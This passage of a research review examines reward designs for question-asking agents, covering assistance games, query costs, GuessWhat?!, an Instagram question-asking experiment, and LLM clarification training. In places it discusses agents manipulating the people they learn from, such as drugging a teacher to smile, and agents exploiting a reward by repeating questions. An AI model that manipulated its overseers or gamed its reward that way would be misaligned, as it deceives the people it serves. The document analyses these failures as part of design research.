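The counterfactual agent on the grid uses a different remedy, related to the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is whatever someone writes in an envelope in the next hour. Such an agent can write the note itself, but it would learn nothing about its goal by doing so if the goal were instead what someone would have written had nobody switched it on. This remedy can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer has to define what would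 have happened. They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal in advance.

An uninfluenceable learning process can still learn the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* gives the examples of an agent that asks an infant what to do and one that finds out what an adult wants and does the opposite. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 paper, described an agent whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile. The agent cannot influence its goal, but it would gain by giving the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter thought the definition was probably a dead end for this reason. That seems too harsh, since the definition does remove the reward for choosing which answer to hear. However, an agent that meets the definition may still have reasons to manipulate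 the people it asks.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a more complete design in which answers serve only as evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game played by a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at first. That function stays the same whatever the robot does, so a question is worth only its value of information.

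In Cake or Death, an unsure robot expects a value of 2 if it asks and 1.5 if it doesn't, so the question is worth 0.5. If the robot already knows the person would say "cake", the question is worth nothing, and it bakes the cake without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the best joint strategies include active learning by the robot and active teaching by the human. They also prove that the human can do better by taking the robot's learning into account than by acting as if alone, because an action that is slightly worse in itself may give the robot more information.

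The design assumes that the human has one fixed reward function and that the robot correctly models how the human's answers depend on it. If the robot treats every "yes" as sincere, it will learn the wrong thing from a "yes" that the wording of its question produced. The design also doesn't account for preferences that people form while answering, which were Armstrong's main worry.

Good strategies are also hard to compute. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because the robot's decision problem under uncertainty is intractable. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. In this version, the human sees the state of the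 world, but the assistant sees only the human's actions.

### Charging for each observation

Answering questions also takes people's time. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that can see a reward only by accepting a fixed penalty, c. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus these penalties. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward might be a patient's recovery and c the cost of an expensive test. The best policy is to observe the reward only when doing so is expected to improve later choices by more than c.

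This rule is difficult to follow because one observation often doesn't change what the agent does. Suppose a person rates an agent's work as 1 or 0, and its usual method averages 0.6. A new method averages 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and the agent gives it a 20% chance of being good. After one rating of 1, the agent expects the new method to average 0.5, so it would still use the old one. After two, it expects 0.68 and would switch. A single rating therefore has no value on its own, and an agent that looked only one question ahead would never ask. Two ratings have a 16% chance of both being 1, and the agent would then gain 0.08 on every later job. Given that chance, the expected gain over 1,000 later jobs is about 12.8. If each rating lowers the agent's total reward by 1, the two trials lower it by about 2.6, including the loss from worse work.

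Krueger and colleagues' own method for simple repeated choices estimates how many observations it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. The agent keeps observing while the total penalty for those observations is below some multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. This method never quite beat the alternatives in their tests, but it coped better with different penalties.

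Krueger and colleagues also tested agents in small worlds that required a series of moves. One was a ten-step path that forked only at the end, so the agent needed to know only the last two rewards. Agents that estimated the value of each observation separately did best there, because they didn't pay to see rewards that they would collect whatever they did. On a ten-step chain, the same agents collected more reward but paid for so many observations that they did worse overall. When the cost was high, an agent that never paid did remarkably well on the chain, which Krueger and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic starting beliefs. They caution that the tests were not a rigorous evaluation.

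Robotics researchers have used similar rules. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) derives a stopping rule under which a robot asks about a person's preferences only while a question's expected value exceeds the penalty for asking it. It also takes into account whether the person can answer. A popular earlier method asked people to choose between movements that looked almost identical. Choosing questions by information gain made them easier to answer and led to faster learning in simulations. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) instead trains a robot to choose at each moment between exploring alone and requesting help. The aim is for the robot to interrupt people only when help is likely to be useful.

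Krueger and colleagues assume that the agent knows the penalty for asking in advance, that the reward arrives at once, and that the agent can ask only about its current action. More importantly, they assume that asking to see a reward doesn't change that reward. A penalty cannot fix a learning process in which asking changes the goal, as the ordinary agent on the grid shows. When it knows only that its parents agree, asking is worth 0.3, so any penalty above 0.3 stops it from asking a useful question. When it already knows that its mother will say "banker", it keeps asking her until the penalty reaches 4.6. When it knows that both parents will say "doctor", it would need a bonus of more than 4.2 before it asked either of them.

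## Guessing games with a question-asking agent

In a guessing game, the agent asks questions to identify a target that the oracle knows, and the answers cannot change this goal. Researchers used such games from about 2016 to compare ways of rewarding questions, since a computer can play thousands of rounds and count the wins. Research has since moved to language-model agents, so these experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

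### Finding an object in a picture

*GuessWhat?!* (2016) introduced a game for two players who look at the same photograph. One player, the oracle, knows which object is the target. The other asks yes-or-no questions, then picks the target from a list of the objects shown only at the end. People asked 5.2 questions on average. They won 95% of games with three objects in the picture and about 70% with 20.

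In the computer version, one program asks the questions, a second acts as the oracle, and a third, the guesser, picks an object after the last answer. The oracle can reply "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The first agents imitated people's questions, and a later one also earned a reward whenever the guesser was right. Zhang, Wu and colleagues thought this reward was too weak a signal to control the quality of each question, so they designed three rewards to replace it in *Asking the Difficult Questions* (2017).

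The agent earns the "goal-achieved" reward only if it wins. With a limit of five questions, a win after J questions is worth

1 + 0.1 × 5/J

so a win after two questions earns 1.25 and a win after five earns 1.1. The "progressive" reward is the change, after each answer, in the probability that the guesser gives to the true target. It is negative if the probability falls.

The informativeness reward gives a question 0.1 if the oracle's answer depends on which object is the target. To check this during training, the program puts each of the agent's questions to the oracle once for every object in the picture, treating each object in turn as the target. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a picture in which every candidate is red. The oracle would answer "yes" to "Is it red?" whichever object was the target, so the answer rules nothing out and the question earns nothing. A nonsensical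 question also earns nothing if the oracle replies "not applicable" for every object.

Zhang and Wu's *Goal oriented VQG*, the published version of the paper, shows a game in which the target is one of several doughnuts. The agent asked whether it was a food, whether it was on the right and whether it was the front one, and the oracle said "yes" each time. The guesser's probability for the correct doughnut was 0.11 after the first answer, 0.56 after the second and 0.72 after the third. The agent therefore earned a progressive reward of 0.45 for the second question and 0.16 for the third. It earned none for the first because there was no earlier answer to compare it with. Winning in three questions added 1.17, and the informativeness reward added at most 0.3. In the same game, the agent rewarded only for winning asked four questions, two of them about position, and the guesser chose the wrong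 doughnut.

### What the informativeness reward misses

The informativeness reward is the same for every question that could distinguish any two objects. The table compares this reward with the information gain from a reliable oracle for a picture with eight equally likely objects.

| Question | Informativeness reward | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for all eight objects | 0 | 0 bits |
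| "Yes" for one of the eight | 0.1 | 0.54 bits |
| "Yes" for four of the eight | 0.1 | 1 bit |
| The previous question again | 0.1 | 0 bits |

The last row shows the most serious problem. The check covers every object in the picture, including those that earlier answers have ruled out, so if a question earns the agent 0.1 the first time, repeating it earns another 0.1.

This also undermines the reward for winning quickly. Suppose the guesser would pick the right object after three questions, each of which earned the informativeness reward. If the agent stops, it earns 1.17 for the win and 0.3 for the questions, a total of 1.47. If it repeats an old question twice and the guesser's pick doesn't change, it earns 1.1 for the win and 0.5 for the questions, a total of 1.6. Without the informativeness reward, stopping would earn more, 1.17 against 1.1.

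The progressive reward doesn't have this fault, because a repeated question earns something only if it raises the guesser's probability for the target. Zhang and Wu note that over a game these rewards add up to just the difference between the final and starting probabilities, as with the potential-based rewards described earlier. They still help in training because the agent gets different credit for questions at different points in the game.

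Zhang and colleagues trained agents with different combinations of rewards. These are the percentages of games won when the agent always chose its most probable next word.

| Reward in training | New targets in training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of people) | 43.5 | 40.8 |
| Winning only | 60.3 | 58.4 |
| Goal-achieved | 61.7 | 59.3 |
| Goal-achieved and informativeness | 62.4 | 59.7 |
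| Goal-achieved and progressive | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| All three | 63.6 | 60.7 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding wins. On new pictures, adding the informativeness reward to the goal-achieved reward improved results by 0.4 points, or by 0.1 if the agent already had the progressive reward. When the agent chose its words in two other ways, the gain was between 0.3 and 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues don't say how much the results varied between training runs, so differences this small could be chance.

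They also counted the questions in won games that would get different answers for different objects. These made up 87.7% of questions from the agent with all three rewards, 86.3% from the agent rewarded only for winning, and 84.7% from the imitator. They take this to confirm that the informativeness reward worked, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the other two rewards. The count also uses the same test as the reward, so it includes repeated questions. Better evidence comes from Zhang and Wu's study in which eight people rated each question's usefulness from 1 to 5. The agent with all three rewards averaged 3.08, against 2.76 for the agent rewarded only for winning and 2.45 for the imitator.

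### Repeated questions and an oracle that could not see colour

Zhang and colleagues give no count of repeated questions, and their code was not public, so others could not easily count them. In *Beyond task success*, Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) counted them for other agents playing the same game with eight questions. The agent rewarded only for winning repeated at least one question word for word in 96.47% of its games, the imitator in 93.5%, and Shekhar and colleagues' own agent, which learned to ask and guess together, in 52.19%. Shekhar and colleagues' agent won 58.4% of its games and the agent rewarded only for winning won 56.3%, so the success rates showed little of the difference in how the two behaved.

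In one game about doughnuts, the agent rewarded only for winning asked "is it in top?" four times in a row, got "yes" each time, then asked "is it top?" and lost. It had to ask eight questions and wasn't penalized for any of them, so it had no reason to avoid wasting the last few. This isn't reward hacking, because the agent got no reward for the repeats. *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (2021) notes that people could stop asking questions whenever they liked. *Ask No More* (2018) let an agent decide when to stop and guess, and the agent's dialogues became less repetitive and contained fewer unnecessary questions.

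The oracle in Zhang and colleagues' experiments answered 21.1% of test questions wrongly. Its input included the question and the target's category and position, but not the picture, so it could only guess at colours. If everything in a picture were red, it might still answer "yes" for an apple and "no" for an umbrella. "Is it red?" would then earn the informativeness reward because the oracle's answers differed, even though every object was red.

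Training seems to have led agents to ask questions that this kind of oracle could answer. Shekhar and colleagues found that the agent rewarded only for winning asked about location in 74.8% of its questions, compared with 40% for people, and about colour in only 0.12%, compared with 15.5% for people. They suggest that the agent relied on position and category because the oracle and the guesser received exactly that information. This was a sensible way to win, but it would not suit a designer who wanted the agent to learn about colours.

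Later systems won far more often. *Answerer in Questioner's Mind* (2018) describes an agent that chose questions by information gain, using its own model of how the oracle would answer. One version, which also excluded pairs of questions that would get the same answer more than 95% of the time, won 78.72% of games with ten questions. *What Should I Ask?* (2019) combined information gain with reinforcement learning and reported better accuracy than earlier systems. *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) used a better guesser and reached 83.32% on new targets in training pictures, close to people's 84.4%. Some of the losses in 2017 were therefore probably due to the guesser, so success rates alone are a poor measure of how good the questions were.

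### Rewarding a better prediction of the whole image

In the games that Bachman and colleagues designed in 2016, the agent itself makes the final judgement. In three of their four tasks, an image is hidden and the agent uses each question to see one block of 4 × 4 pixels. The program removes each question once the agent has asked it, which prevents exact repeats without any penalty. This works because the answers never change and the agent keeps a perfect record of them.

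| Task | Questions allowed | Correct | Correct with random questions | Correct with the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a digit among clutter | 41 | 95.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Check a statement about coloured shapes | 20 | 96% | 71% | 98.2% |
| Say whether a face has some feature, such as a hat | 20 | 87.1% | 76.5% | 88.3% |

In the digit task, the limit of 41 blocks covered about 6% of the image. When the agent also had a blurred view of the whole image, it needed only ten questions to reach 97.5% accuracy. In the face task, it was right 83.1% of the time after two questions, having seen less than 1% of the picture.

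The reward was the sum of two parts. One was for the task, such as the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the right label. The other was for learning, measured by the improvement in logarithmic score described earlier, here for the agent's prediction of the complete image. The agent could therefore earn a reward for a question whose answer helped it predict blocks it had not asked to see.

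As with the coin toss, this rewards the agent for learning things that don't matter to the task. If the agent has to decide whether someone is wearing glasses, seeing a block of patterned wallpaper might improve its prediction of the image more than seeing part of the frames. The task reward then has to be large enough to make the agent look at the face instead.

Bachman and colleagues say that the learning reward can improve performance on the task, but they report no comparison of results with and without it, and they left it out of the digit task. The comparison with random questions shows that the agent chose its questions well, but not which of the two rewards taught it to do so.

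Their fourth task was based on Hangman. The agent had to uncover 16 characters of text by naming one character at a time, and the program showed every place where that character appeared. The reward was 1 for a character in the text and −1 for a character not in it, so a guess with probability p of being right had an expected reward of 2p − 1. This is 0.98 for a character the agent is 99% sure of and 0 for one it is 50% sure of. The rule favours questions with known answers, as did the reward for predicting replies in the two-box example. This is reasonable in Hangman because the agent has to fill in the characters it is sure of anyway and can collect the reward for each only once.

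### When the agent can ask or act

*Asking for Knowledge* added the choice of whether to ask. At each step, the agent either acts or sends a query made of a function word (such as "where's"), an adjective and a noun. The oracle returns any stored fact that matches the query, relevant or not. Otherwise it replies "I don't know", so a malformed query gets the same reply as a sensible one that matches no stored fact.

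Asking a question carried no direct penalty, but it used a time step, and training gave less weight to later rewards. The agent earned a bonus of 0.1 for each new reply related to the task. In the text-based cooking games, a win was worth 1, and each step of delay cut its value by a tenth. An agent about to win could take 1 immediately, or ask one more rewarded question and get 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. If the win were ten steps away, its present value would be about 0.35. Another question would reduce that by 0.035 but earn 0.1, so the agent would gain by asking it. Discounting was therefore too weak to deter needless questions until the agent ran out of new facts or approached the 20-step limit.

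Liu and colleagues suspected that their agent asked too many questions. The clearest sign of this comes from the hardest cooking games, which no agent ever won. Their agent's total reward still rose during training, so it must have been collecting bonuses.

In the grid worlds, each step of delay reduced the reward by only 1%, so the penalty for extra questions was even smaller, but there were fewer relevant facts to ask about. Liu and colleagues listed the useful questions for each task and measured how well the agent's questions matched the list.

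| Pair of tasks | Share of questions that were useful and not repeats | Share of useful questions asked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a danger tile, find a favourite toy | 98.9% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Find a toy in a box, find the key to a door | 80.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Find a favourite toy, find the key to a door | 77.1% | 56.0% | 98.7% |

In the last pair, the agent wasted almost a quarter of its questions and failed to ask many useful ones. It still succeeded because it could search the rooms and try the keys. Asking saved time when the agent did it well. The agent took an average of 16.8 steps, including queries, to find a favourite toy, while an agent that could not ask took 30.2.

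Agents asked more needless questions in unfamiliar situations. One task combined finding a toy in a box with avoiding a danger tile. An agent trained on this combination asked four questions in most games, the ideal number, and succeeded 90.3% of the time. An agent trained only on other combinations asked more questions and succeeded 22.1% of the time.

### Why the calculation rarely works outside a game

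Designers could assess questions in these games because they had built the worlds the questions were about. In the picture game, Zhang and colleagues had a list of every possible target and a program that could answer as if any of them were the real one. With eight objects and five questions, the informativeness reward requires 40 answers from the oracle, and the agent sees five of them. Bachman and colleagues had the hidden image, and Liu and colleagues could write down in advance which facts each task required.

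The calculation also works for open questions. In *Asking More Informative Questions for Grounded Retrieval* (2023), an agent can ask them to find one image among 10 or 100. If it asks what colour the dog is and the target has no dog, for example, the answerer needs a way to reply that the question doesn't apply. This undefined answer can be useful, since it rules out 40 of 100 pictures if 40 contain a dog. A fixed penalty for undefined answers would discourage the question, but a designer with the full set of pictures can work out how useful the answer would be.

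Outside a game, the designer usually has no such list. Someone who asks a program for help with a letter may not have a finished letter in mind, and the program's designer can't list every letter the person might accept. The designer also can't ask the person how they would have answered each question if they had wanted something else. A second model could estimate those answers, but its mistakes would then affect the reward, as the oracle's did when it had to guess which objects were red.

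## An agent that questioned strangers on Instagram

Outside a game, people can ignore a question. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared several rewards in that setting. For eight months, agents built at Stanford University posted questions under strangers' photos on Instagram. The Brown Institute's *A 2018-19 Magic Grant Profile* describes a predecessor, ELIA, which also asked about Instagram photos and aimed to ask questions that people were likely to answer.

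Each agent received a new photo and asked one question about it, such as "What type of dessert is that in the picture?" A program looked for an answer in the person's reply. The researchers trained a separate vision model on these answers to improve its ability to answer questions about photos. They measured its accuracy on 50,104 social media photos with questions and answers that they had collected through paid workers.

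Most questions got no answer. Even the most successful design at first got informative replies to only 22% of its questions. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021), which covers earlier Instagram experiments by the same group, reports that 95.52% of the replies to relevant questions were informative. An "undefined answer" on Instagram was therefore usually silence rather than a useless reply.

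### How the two rewards worked

The agent's reward was a weighted sum,

R = α·R_interaction + (1 − α)·R_knowledge

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

The interaction reward was for getting an answer. Each question the agent had posted became a positive example if the reply contained an answer and a negative example if it did not. A classifier trained on these examples scored any pair of photo and question between 0 and 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. If the scores are accurate probabilities of getting an answer, the reward equals, on average, a flat reward of 1 for each answer. An agent with α = 1 is therefore a close test, with human answerers, of the flat reward in the two-box example.

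The researchers used a classifier because reinforcement learning can take hundreds of millions of attempts, and people would stop replying long before that. A classifier can score questions that nobody has posted. But if it overrates some kind of question, the agent is rewarded for asking such questions until enough have gone unanswered for the classifier to learn from them.

The classifier also depended on the program that read the replies. Krishna's lecture slides, *The challenge with interacting with models*, give that program's precision as 0.73 and its recall as 0.67. Out of 100 real answers, it would find 67 and mistake about 25 other replies for answers. The total would be nearly right, but more than a quarter of the replies it counted would not be answers. The researchers also used a program of this kind to calculate their response rates, so a rise in the rate could be partly due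 to the agent moving to questions whose replies were easier for the program to read. The accuracy test avoids this problem because its answers came from paid workers.

The reward also did not depend on whether an answer was true. *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives the example of a photo of a person with an unfamiliar animal. The question "What type of animal is that?" might get the sarcastic reply "That's a human", which would count as an answer. "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get a correction, "No, that's a deer", so a wrong guess can be a good way to ask.

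The knowledge reward was the vision model's uncertainty about the answer. If the model could not recognise deer, a question about a deer earned a high reward. Once people had identified enough deer, the model became more confident and the reward fell. As with the separate predictor in the two-box example, the agent could not gain by misstating what it knew. Here, retraining also kept the measure of uncertainty up to date.

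However, uncertainty is a poor guide when the model is confidently wrong. Krishna's slides show the agent asking "What is the cat doing?" about a goat, and the person replying that it is a goat trying to climb a tree. If the vision model was sure that it saw a cat, asking which animal it was would have earned almost no reward. Krishna lists the failure to use such corrections as a limitation. The model can also be uncertain about questions that no amount of training would help it answer, so this reward has the same weakness as the Shannon version of the knowledge-seeking agent.

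### What the four agents asked

Krishna and colleagues deployed four agents and allowed each at least 200,000 questions. Two received only one of the rewards each. The baseline agent received both, plus a reward for grammatical language, but it had more freedom in how it worded its questions.

| Agent | Share of questions with informative replies | Vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Combined (both rewards) | Rose from 22% to 33% | Reached 39.44% accuracy |
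| Answers only (interaction reward) | Highest of the four | Did not improve |
| Uncertainty only (knowledge reward) | Fell | Levelled off at about 31.4% |
| Baseline (both rewards, free wording) | Fell until the researchers stopped it | Received no useful data |

As critics of a flat answer reward would expect, the answers-only agent came to rely on a small set of easy questions, such as what time of day a picture was taken or what colour a shirt was. People answered these more often than any other agent's questions, but the vision model learned little from them. It began to overfit, giving only times and colours as answers.

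In his slides, Krishna describes this as asking questions whose answers the agent already knows, such as "What color is the grass?" The published results support a slightly different description. The interaction reward depends on what people are willing to answer, regardless of what the vision model has learned, so it favours questions that are easy for people. The model may not have known the colour of a particular shirt, but after thousands of similar answers it had little left to learn from such questions, and they still brought the same reward.

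The uncertainty-only agent had the opposite problem. Its reward came from active learning, a family of methods that choose the examples whose labels would help a model most and usually assume that someone will label them. On Instagram the agent asked longer and harder questions, such as "Are these tools designed for someone left handed or right handed?", and people lost interest. It posted 274,893 questions and got about 30,000 answers.

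The combined agent asked 236,000 questions and got about 70,000 answers, and the vision model's accuracy rose from 18.13% to 39.44%. Krishna and colleagues give the improvement as 112% in their abstract, although these two figures imply 118%. They also report a 25.6% advantage over active learning, which is a relative difference. Active learning reached 31.4%, about eight percentage points lower.

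The combined agent won this comparison because it got more than twice as many answers as the uncertainty-only agent, from fewer questions. When the researchers plotted accuracy against answers received instead of questions asked, the two agents did about equally well. The combined agent's answers were therefore about as useful to the vision model, even though part of its reward was for being answered.

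Krishna and colleagues contradict themselves about how far the response rates of the uncertainty-only agent and the baseline fell. They first say that the uncertainty-only agent ended at 6% and the baseline at 12.3%. Later they say that they stopped the baseline when it reached 6%, and they give 12.3% as the uncertainty-only agent's rate. The uncertainty-only agent's totals support the first account. It received about 30,000 answers to 274,893 questions, an average of 10.9%, and a rate that fell steadily to 12.3% could not have an average below 12.3%. But the 30,000 may be a very rough figure, so it is safest not to say which agent ended at which rate. In both accounts, both agents' response rates fell with each round of training.

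### Why the baseline broke down

The baseline shows that a sensible reward is not enough if the agent has too many bad ways to pursue it. The agent could change how it put words together, so it had every possible sentence to explore. Many of its questions were incoherent, which Krishna's slides illustrate with questions like "What umbrella is upside blue?" Fewer people answered, so the agent had fewer good examples to learn from, which led to even fewer answers.

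The other agents chose numbers rather than words. Before the experiment, the researchers had trained a program to compress human questions into lists of 500 numbers and to turn such lists back into sentences. For each photo, the agent chose a list, and the second half of the program turned it into a question. That half stayed fixed during the experiment, so the reward could influence what the agent asked about but could not teach it to write gibberish. In *Ask Before You Act*, Murphy and colleagues dealt with the same problem by penalising syntax errors. The baseline's reward for grammatical language had a similar purpose, but it did not keep the questions coherent.

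This part of the experiment is the most dated. Krishna notes that the project began before foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and used much smaller models. A current language model could easily write a coherent question about an umbrella. But even if the answers-only agent had written fluently, it would still have had no reason to stop asking about shirts.

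### Why adding the rewards can still go wrong

The combined reward worked better than either part alone, but adding the two parts is an odd way to combine them. The vision model learns something only if the question is informative and somebody answers it. With a sum, a question that fails completely on one part can still earn a large reward from the other.

Suppose an agent can ask one of three questions about a photo, with the following invented values.

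| Question | Chance of an answer | Model's uncertainty | Sum with α = 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the shirt? | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| What kind of flowers are those? | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Are those tools for a left-handed person? | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.018 |

An agent rewarded only for answers asks about the shirt, and one rewarded only for uncertainty asks about the tools. With equal weights, the agent asks about the flowers, which is the best choice. It asks about the flowers only when α is between about 0.44 and 0.71. Below that range it asks about the tools, and above it, about the shirt.

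The order can also change as the model learns. If answers about flowers reduce the uncertainty from 0.6 to 0.2, the sum for that question falls to 0.3 and the agent switches to asking about the tools. Almost nobody answers the question about tools, so the model stays uncertain, the reward stays high, and the agent could keep asking it indefinitely. This may partly explain why the uncertainty-only agent kept asking questions that people ignored.

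Multiplying the two numbers would avoid the trap in this example. After the model has learned about flowers, the products are 0.08 for the flowers, 0.06 for the shirt and 0.018 for the tools, so the agent would keep asking about flowers until the shirt had the higher product. The surprise reward in the two-box example had this form, because an undefined answer received no reward. The combined agent on Instagram evidently avoided the worst of the problem, since its response rate rose throughout the experiment, but a designer who copied the formula would have to choose α carefully.

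### The questions that disappeared

Even the combined agent moved towards questions that were easy to answer. Krishna and colleagues sorted its questions into 21 categories and compared the odds of each at the start and end of the deployment. By the end, the agent asked more about materials, colours and whether something was present ("Is that a bear?"), and more often mentioned things it had recognised ("What is in front of the teddy?").

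The agent asked fewer questions that involved counting, such as "How many cars are in the scene?", and fewer about what people were doing or why. The researchers explain that such questions take more effort or have several possible answers, and they take the change as evidence that the agent had learned the community's norms. The change is also a mild form of under-asking. A vision model that cannot count needs answers to counting questions, but asking many of them lowered the agent's reward. The overall accuracy score could still rise, because it doesn't show which kinds of question the model had got better at.

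Rewording the questions might recover some of these answers, though probably not all. The researchers hired people to edit the agent's questions so that they would get more replies but keep their purpose. The edited questions had a response rate of 37%, compared with 33% for the combined agent by the end. Better wording alone would therefore have brought in only a few more answers. The answers-only agent got its high rate by changing what it asked about.

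Wording can also raise the response rate without making a question more informative. In the group's earlier Instagram experiments, the researchers added "social strategies", or ways of framing a request to make people more willing to help, to questions. The choice of strategy significantly affected the rate of informative replies, but whether the agent or a person wrote the addition had no significant effect overall. An agent rewarded for answers could therefore collect more reward by learning to ask the same dull questions more persuasively. To protect against malicious uses, Krishna suggests in his slides that designers should publish the rewards such agents use.

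The Instagram experiment provides little evidence of how far that would go, because paid workers checked every question and blocked any that seemed rude or offensive. The agent therefore could not learn whether provocative questions would draw many replies. Stanford HAI adds that users could not start a conversation with the agent, so they could not organise to corrupt what it learned, as users had done with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

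### Whether the results would hold elsewhere

All the evidence comes from one platform. According to Krishna's slides, the agents used only public posts with common hashtags that encourage engagement, so the people who posted them may have been unusually willing to talk. Every question began with "We are a computer science research project", which might have appealed to people who like to help researchers. Identifying the agent as an AI made no statistically significant difference to the response rate, so novelty probably does not explain the answers. But people at a hospital or a software company would have different reasons to ignore a question.

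The platform also affects the accuracy figures. With the same number of labels from existing datasets, the vision model improved only from 11.24% to 17.45%, less than it did with the agent's answers. But the test photos came from social media, as did the agent's training photos, and Krishna and colleagues reasonably conclude that the agent adapted to that material. The comparison does not show that its answers would be better training data for a vision model used elsewhere.

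The comparison between rewards is more reliable than the exact numbers. Each agent was deployed only once, so we can't tell how much a second deployment would have differed, and the groups of people who saw their questions were not identical. Still, the agents started with the same amount of data and the same basic architecture, and they diverged in the directions we would expect from their rewards. The gap between 30,000 and 70,000 answers is also too large for a few unusually helpful users to explain.

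The reward did not account for the time of people who did not answer. About 166,000 of the combined agent's questions got no informative reply, compared with about 245,000 for the uncertainty-only agent. The university's ethics board approved the study, and the researchers messaged each user 48 hours after the question with an address for withdrawing an answer. Krishna's rule for limiting the burden was to stop an agent that was not getting positive reactions or responses. That rule would stop the baseline, but the answers-only agent would easily pass, even though its questions took up people's time and did almost nothing to improve the vision model.

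## Language models that ask users for missing details

A request such as "book me a flight next week" leaves out the date, the airport and the budget. A language model may guess these details instead of asking for them, or ask about something the user has already said. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning to reduce both mistakes. In their experiments the oracle is the user, and a second language model usually plays that role.

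### Rewarding questions about hidden text

Huang and colleagues built their training tasks from DOLOMITES, a collection of writing tasks from 266 professionals in 25 fields. Each task has an objective, some facts, a recommended procedure and a specification of the finished document. The agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, sees only the objective and the facts. It may ask up to five questions of a simulated user that can read the whole task. GPT-4o then writes the document using the answers.

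For each question, the simulated user lists the sentences it would draw on to answer. The reward is

r(q) = 1 if A(q) ∩ H ≠ ∅, and 0 otherwise

where A(q) is the set of sentences it lists for question q, and H is the set of sentences in the hidden procedure and specification. A question about a fact in the original request earns nothing, and neither does a question that no hidden sentence answers.

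The rule is crude in other ways. As written, H doesn't change during the conversation, so the agent can earn another reward of 1 by asking about a sentence the user has already revealed. A question that uncovers one minor sentence earns as much as one that uncovers ten, and "What else should I know?" would probably earn the reward too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the opposite error, in which a sensible question earns nothing because its answer isn't in the hidden text.

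A judge model scored each document against a checklist taken from the hidden specification. The average score was 0.65 with the trained agent, 0.50 with the same model before training, and 0.51 when GPT-4o asked the questions. When the Qwen model was trained on sample conversations instead, its score fell to 0.46. The question reward raised the score from 0.45 to 0.71 in the humanities, but only from 0.48 to 0.53 in technology.

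The agent earns rewards for uncovering the text that the checklist comes from, so part of the gain may come from asking for the marking criteria. Asking for them is useful if the user has a specification in mind, but many users don't. More independent evidence comes from three annotators who compared the agent with OpenAI's o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the agent's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%. For outlines of the finished documents, the figures were 50% and 22%.

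However, the annotators judged how inspiring the questions would be in a brainstorming session and didn't have to answer them. For a primary-school maths plan, the agent asked how to build on existing knowledge while using varied teaching methods for different abilities. The simulated user could answer because it had an expert's procedure. A teacher who wanted help with the plan might have hoped to get the answer from the model.

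### Rewarding replies that change the next action

*InfoPO* describes a reward that needs no list of hidden facts, because it measures how much a reply changes the agent's next action. Suppose the agent asks a question, receives reply o, and then produces an action made of L tokens (words or parts of words), y₁ to y_L. The program calculates how probable the model finds these tokens after the real reply, and again after replacing the reply with "No information found." The reward for the question is

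r = (1/L) Σ [log π(yₖ | h, o, y₍<k₎) − log π(yₖ | h, ∅, y₍<k₎)]

where π is the model's probability, h is the conversation before the reply, ∅ is the replacement text, and y₍<k₎ stands for the tokens before yₖ.

Suppose the agent asks for the departure airport, hears "Boston", and searches for flights with a ten-token command. The model gives the token "Boston" a probability of 0.9 with the reply and 0.01 without it, and the other nine tokens have the same probabilities either way. The reward is log(90)/10, or 0.45. If the agent's next action would have been the same without the reply, the reward is 0.

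This formula includes the user's reply, unlike the mutual-information reward that Murphy and colleagues considered. *InfoPO* proves that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, so an agent would earn nothing for a question whose answer it could predict.

But the proof compares the real reply with an average over all the replies the user might give, while the program compares it with "No information found." If the agent is 99% sure that the user lives in Boston, averaging over possible replies would hardly change its next action. "No information found" might make it ask again, so hearing "Boston" could still earn a reward. The researchers tried three other replacements, including random tokens, and the average measure changed by less than 7%, so the wording matters little. But all four replacements represent a missing reply instead of a predictable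 one.

The reward also depends on the agent's own probabilities, which could bring back the problem of misreported ignorance. For example, an agent that began every message by repeating the user's words would make each message depend heavily on the reply. The design limits this incentive by crediting only the question that prompted the reply, so the reward does not directly reinforce the repetition.

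The full method combines this reward with one for completing the task. The agent makes five attempts at each task, and the program standardises both rewards within the group. The combined signal is

A = A_task + β·g·A_info, with g = 1/(1 + e^(σ/T))

where β is the weight on information, σ is the standard deviation of the five task rewards, and T is a constant. If all five attempts earn the same task reward, A_task is 0 and the model can learn only from the information reward. Early in training, this was true of 31% of groups in the programming tasks and 76% in the customer-service tasks, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

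When the outcomes differ, g falls and the task reward matters more. T determines how far g falls. For scores between 0 and 1, σ can reach about 0.5. At that value, with T = 0.5, the setting for programming, g falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so the information reward keeps about half its maximum influence. With T = 0.05, the setting for customer service, g falls almost to zero.

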